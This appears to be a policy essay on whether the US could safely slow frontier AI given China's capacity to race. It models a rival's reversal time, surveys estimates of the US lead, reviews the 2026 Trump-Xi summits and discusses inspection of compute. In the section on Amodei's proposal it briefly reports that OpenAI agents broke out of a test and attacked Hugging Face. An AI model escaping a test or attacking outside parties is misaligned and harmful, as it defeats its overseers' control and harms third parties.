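### Forecasts that depend on the leader

Washington can influence several of these observations, so forecasters of Chinese behaviour should state what they assume about American behaviour. In the worked example, the probability that China is racing is 9 percent while it lacks chips. If the United States lifted its export controls, China could begin to race if only a lack of chips had been holding it back, and the probability could rise to 45 percent. A leading power that needed the probability to be under 10 percent could rely on Chinese restraint while China lacked chips, but not after the controls were lifted.

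Some published forecasts already take this form. In May 2026 Anthropic described two possible versions of 2028 that depended on American chip policy. In one, Washington left gaps in its controls and Chinese companies caught up with or overtook American ones. Anthropic favours tighter controls, so its choice of scenarios is not neutral. Plan A instead varies whether Washington offers a deal.

In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. This claim is about China's capability, so it could be true even if China wanted to race.

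The table lists what each kind of Chinese state might do under four American policies. The entries are conjectures that follow from the definitions, not findings.

| American policy | State that is racing | State that prefers diffusion | State that lacks chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present pace and controls | Pools the chips it has | Continues with applications | Follows as closely as it can |
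| Keep the pace but lift the controls | Races faster | Buys chips mainly to run services | Begins to race |
| Slow down alone | Tries to overtake | Continues with applications | Tries to overtake as far as its chips allow |
| Offer an inspected slowdown | Refuses if it expects to win | Accepts at little cost | Probably accepts a tie |

Lifting the export controls would best reveal whether China focuses on diffusion by preference or because it lacks chips, but it would be dangerous if the reason is a lack of chips. A limited sale is a safer test, and Washington's approval of H200 exports was one, whether or not Washington intended it.

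A single figure for "the chance that China races" hides how much that chance depends on the policy China is responding to. Suppose a forecaster puts it at 10 percent after an offer of inspected limits and 50 percent after a one-sided American slowdown, and considers the two policies equally likely. The average is 30 percent, which is three times the forecaster's estimate for the offer and well below the estimate for the slowdown.

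## How quickly a rival could change course

China's leaders could be holding back today and change their minds next spring. A leading power that relies on their restraint therefore has to consider reversal time, the time a state that has held back would need to start racing in earnest. If China needed three years, the United States could slow down on fairly weak evidence of Chinese intentions, because it would have time to correct a mistake. But even perfect knowledge of what Xi Jinping wants today would offer little protection if China needed only a month.

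### A worked example

Suppose both countries have stopped making their AI more capable, with the leader 12 months ahead, and the rival secretly starts again. The leader notices after 4 months and needs 2 more to get its own work back to full speed, so it makes no progress for 6 months after the rival restarts.

A rival that needs 9 months to mobilise gains nothing, because the leader is back at full speed 3 months before the rival gets going. A rival that needs only 1 month has 5 months in which it advances and the leader does not. If it moves at the leader's normal speed, it gains 5 months and cuts the lead to 7. The general formula is:

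months gained = speed × (warning time + restart time − mobilisation time)

Speed here means the rival's speed divided by the leader's normal speed. The gain is zero if the sum in brackets is negative. The most important assumption is that this speed is 1. The table shows how much the result depends on this speed and on the size of the lead.

| Time to mobilise | Speed | Months gained | What is left of a 12-month lead | What is left of a 5-month lead |
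|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 month | 1 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 month | 2 | 10 | 2 | The rival is 5 months ahead |

The example also assumes that the rival had stopped. Chinese companies have not stopped, and a fast follower that kept its pace while the United States paused would erase the American lead even if Beijing made no secret decision to race.

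### What China would have to do first

Beijing can decide quickly. It rewrote its draft rules for chatbots within three months in 2023 and loosened its limits on H200 chips within months in 2026. The time in the example is counted from when the order goes out, so a long Politburo debate beforehand would help the leading power only if word of it leaked. After the order, officials could gather chips, buildings and researchers at the same time, and the total time would depend on whichever took longest.

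China could bring in some chips within weeks, but making many more at home would take years. If the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in early November are still there, letting them in would add roughly 30 percent to the computing power in China. When Beijing relented in July, the first small deliveries came the following month. China's refusal of these chips is some of the best evidence that it is not racing, but the unused stock would also let it change course faster.

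Building data centres takes longer. With servers and cooling, 600,000 H200s would need about 0.9 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. They would also need buildings that can hold more than seven times the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. A campus of that size usually takes more than a year to build. The American company xAI said it installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it used an empty factory instead of constructing a new building. China could also save time by using existing data centres, if as many of them are partly idle as in early 2025.

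Finding researchers would probably be Beijing's smallest problem. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese AI developers, so a national project would not have to train scientists from scratch. But it would have to get competing developers to work together, which could take many months. Beijing could avoid that problem by giving more chips to DeepSeek alone.

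China could probably start racing at one existing laboratory within a month or two, while a national project in new data centres would take a year or more. Both figures are rough, because the evidence comes from smaller decisions than the decision to race.

### New data centres or a short cut

A rival that builds new data centres gives the leader plenty of warning, because satellites can detect the construction. A rival that relies on better algorithms, copying or theft gives much less. DeepSeek already has enough chips for a training run as large as those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if it changed how it used those chips.

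Having less compute would limit how much time a rival could gain. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The Chinese laboratory's speed in the formula would then be about 0.5. Even if the leader took 8 months to notice, a rival that mobilised in 1 month would gain only about 4.5 months. But three or four Chinese laboratories that pooled their chips would have about as much compute as the American one.

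A rival that steals the leader's best model catches up at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" because laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state. A government could tighten security by isolating researchers on a military base without phones, but the AI Futures Project expects that many would quit.

A rival can catch up with a paused leader by stealing or distilling its models, but it can't get ahead that way. Anthropic says Chinese companies are using distillation to close the gap rapidly, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less worth stealing, though this would no longer hold China back once it had caught up.

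Anthropic thinks chips matter more than copying. Tarun Chhabra (2025), one of its executives, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The company competes with Chinese developers and has long campaigned for tighter controls, but its argument is sound for a rival that needs to overtake the leader, not just catch up.

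### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates of the American lead in 2026 are well below 12 months. Analysts usually measure the lead by how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model. Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including some with questions that developers cannot have seen. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), uses early results to place Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index.

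| Estimate | American lead | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, varying from 4 to 14 | Index of many benchmarks |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
| scaling01, for Kimi K3 in July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Preliminary score on Epoch AI's index |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 | About 3 months | Common index of leading models |

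Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On another popular index, which gives more weight to agents and short coding problems, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind. Moonshot's announcement reported 35 benchmarks, of which 24 covered vision or agents and none covered cyberattacks. CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber skills, but its first estimate was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wide margin of error.

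A gap in test scores is even harder to interpret. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. If scores are rising slowly, a 2.7 percent lead could represent many months of work.

All the figures in the table measure past gaps, but a leader thinking of slowing down needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the present frontier, which can be longer. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Zhipu would need 8 to 9 months to match Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, with a plausible range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. Release dates also understate the lead, because Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November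 that the gap might widen to nine months because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Liang Wenfeng's guesses for DeepSeek ranged from six months to two years.

A lead of four to nine months fits most of this evidence. The quick rival in the example gains five months, which would erase a four-month lead and cut a nine-month lead by more than half.

### What three summits produced

An agreement could turn a rival's choice to hold back into a commitment if it made a secret start slower or easier to notice. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, but no published account of their talks mentions inspections or limits on AI training.

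After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but it gave no date, and a week later Washington had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. Trump mentioned working together on safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University acknowledged that by September Beijing had still not said publicly what it wanted from the dialogue. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) recommended starting with emergency contact points and avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks.

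The September summit in Washington came closest to Xiao's first suggestion. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, though CBS News reported no major breakthroughs. A hotline may stop an accident from becoming a war, but neither side would learn from it whether the other is training a larger model.

The US and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention this. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's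 security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation. The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong, but a promise that only one side has published is a weak commitment, and this one concerns how armies use AI, not how capable the AI becomes.

Against Xiao's advice, the Commerce Department issued its new restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting. The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the restrictions among the threats to the two countries' détente. The restrictions probably lengthen China's reversal time, since its laboratories will have fewer chips. They may also make Beijing less willing to accept limits, which would make the United States more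 likely to need the time it has gained. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The proposal to "pace the frontier"

The phrase comes from a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hajdari (2026) noted at the time that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

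In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and over the summer a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
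2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei treats China mainly as a limit on the second step. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects (discussed in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed more than that, he thinks, China could take the lead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and dominate democracies militarily.

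This rule allows less time than Amodei hopes for. He writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but a lead of four to nine months is shorter than that. The rest would have to come from a deal with China, a longer lead, or Chinese companies slowing down because they had less to copy. The lead also has to cover the risk of a surprise. With an eight-month lead, the United States could give up only three months of it by going slower and still stay level with the quick rival in the example.

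Parrack is more optimistic, because he thinks the American advantage in chips matters more than a few months of research. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. Bauschard objects that Amodei does not explain how a small lead in models would become military domination. He adds that Beijing might respond to a large American lead by acting against Taiwan while it thought it still could.

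Chinese reactions were hostile. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), experts interviewed by Global Times said that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not were trying to contain China. The technology site TechRadar reported in a headline that China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic". The suspicion is understandable, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. That would explain the hostility even if China does not want to race, because a state content to be second might still refuse to promise to stay there.

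### What inspectors could check

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic has said that a real slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026) reports that two of the company's leaders, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, expect this to be harder than traditional arms control.

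*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) classifies verification methods by whether they need the other country's cooperation. A country can study satellite images of a rival's data centres by itself, but it needs the rival's permission to find out what the chips inside are doing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to make AI more capable from 64 percent to 19 percent and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

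| What a government would want to know | Whether outsiders could verify it |
|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Mostly, from satellite images and records of chip sales |
| How a declared data centre uses its chips | Probably, if auditors can work inside it |
| Whether a small hidden cluster exists | Poorly, as the wide range of estimates for smuggled chips suggests |
| Whether researchers have found a better algorithm | Hardly at all |
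| Whether a rival has stolen a model | Only if someone detects the theft |
| What leaders will want next year | No |

Even good inspections would miss some chips. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of China's chips, the share the AI Futures Project allows for in Plan A, the hidden ones would have the computing power of about 30,000 H100s, more than DeepSeek had in May. In about 100 days, they could complete a training run as large as those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but they would be far less useful for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

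Inspections can also help even if they don't catch everything. If they cut the warning time in the example from 4 months to 1, the quick rival would gain 2 months instead of 5, which would not erase a five-month lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare such measures. The incident channel does not provide them, and neither would the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. American audits of American laboratories would do little to reassure the Chinese government unless its officials could check the auditors' work.
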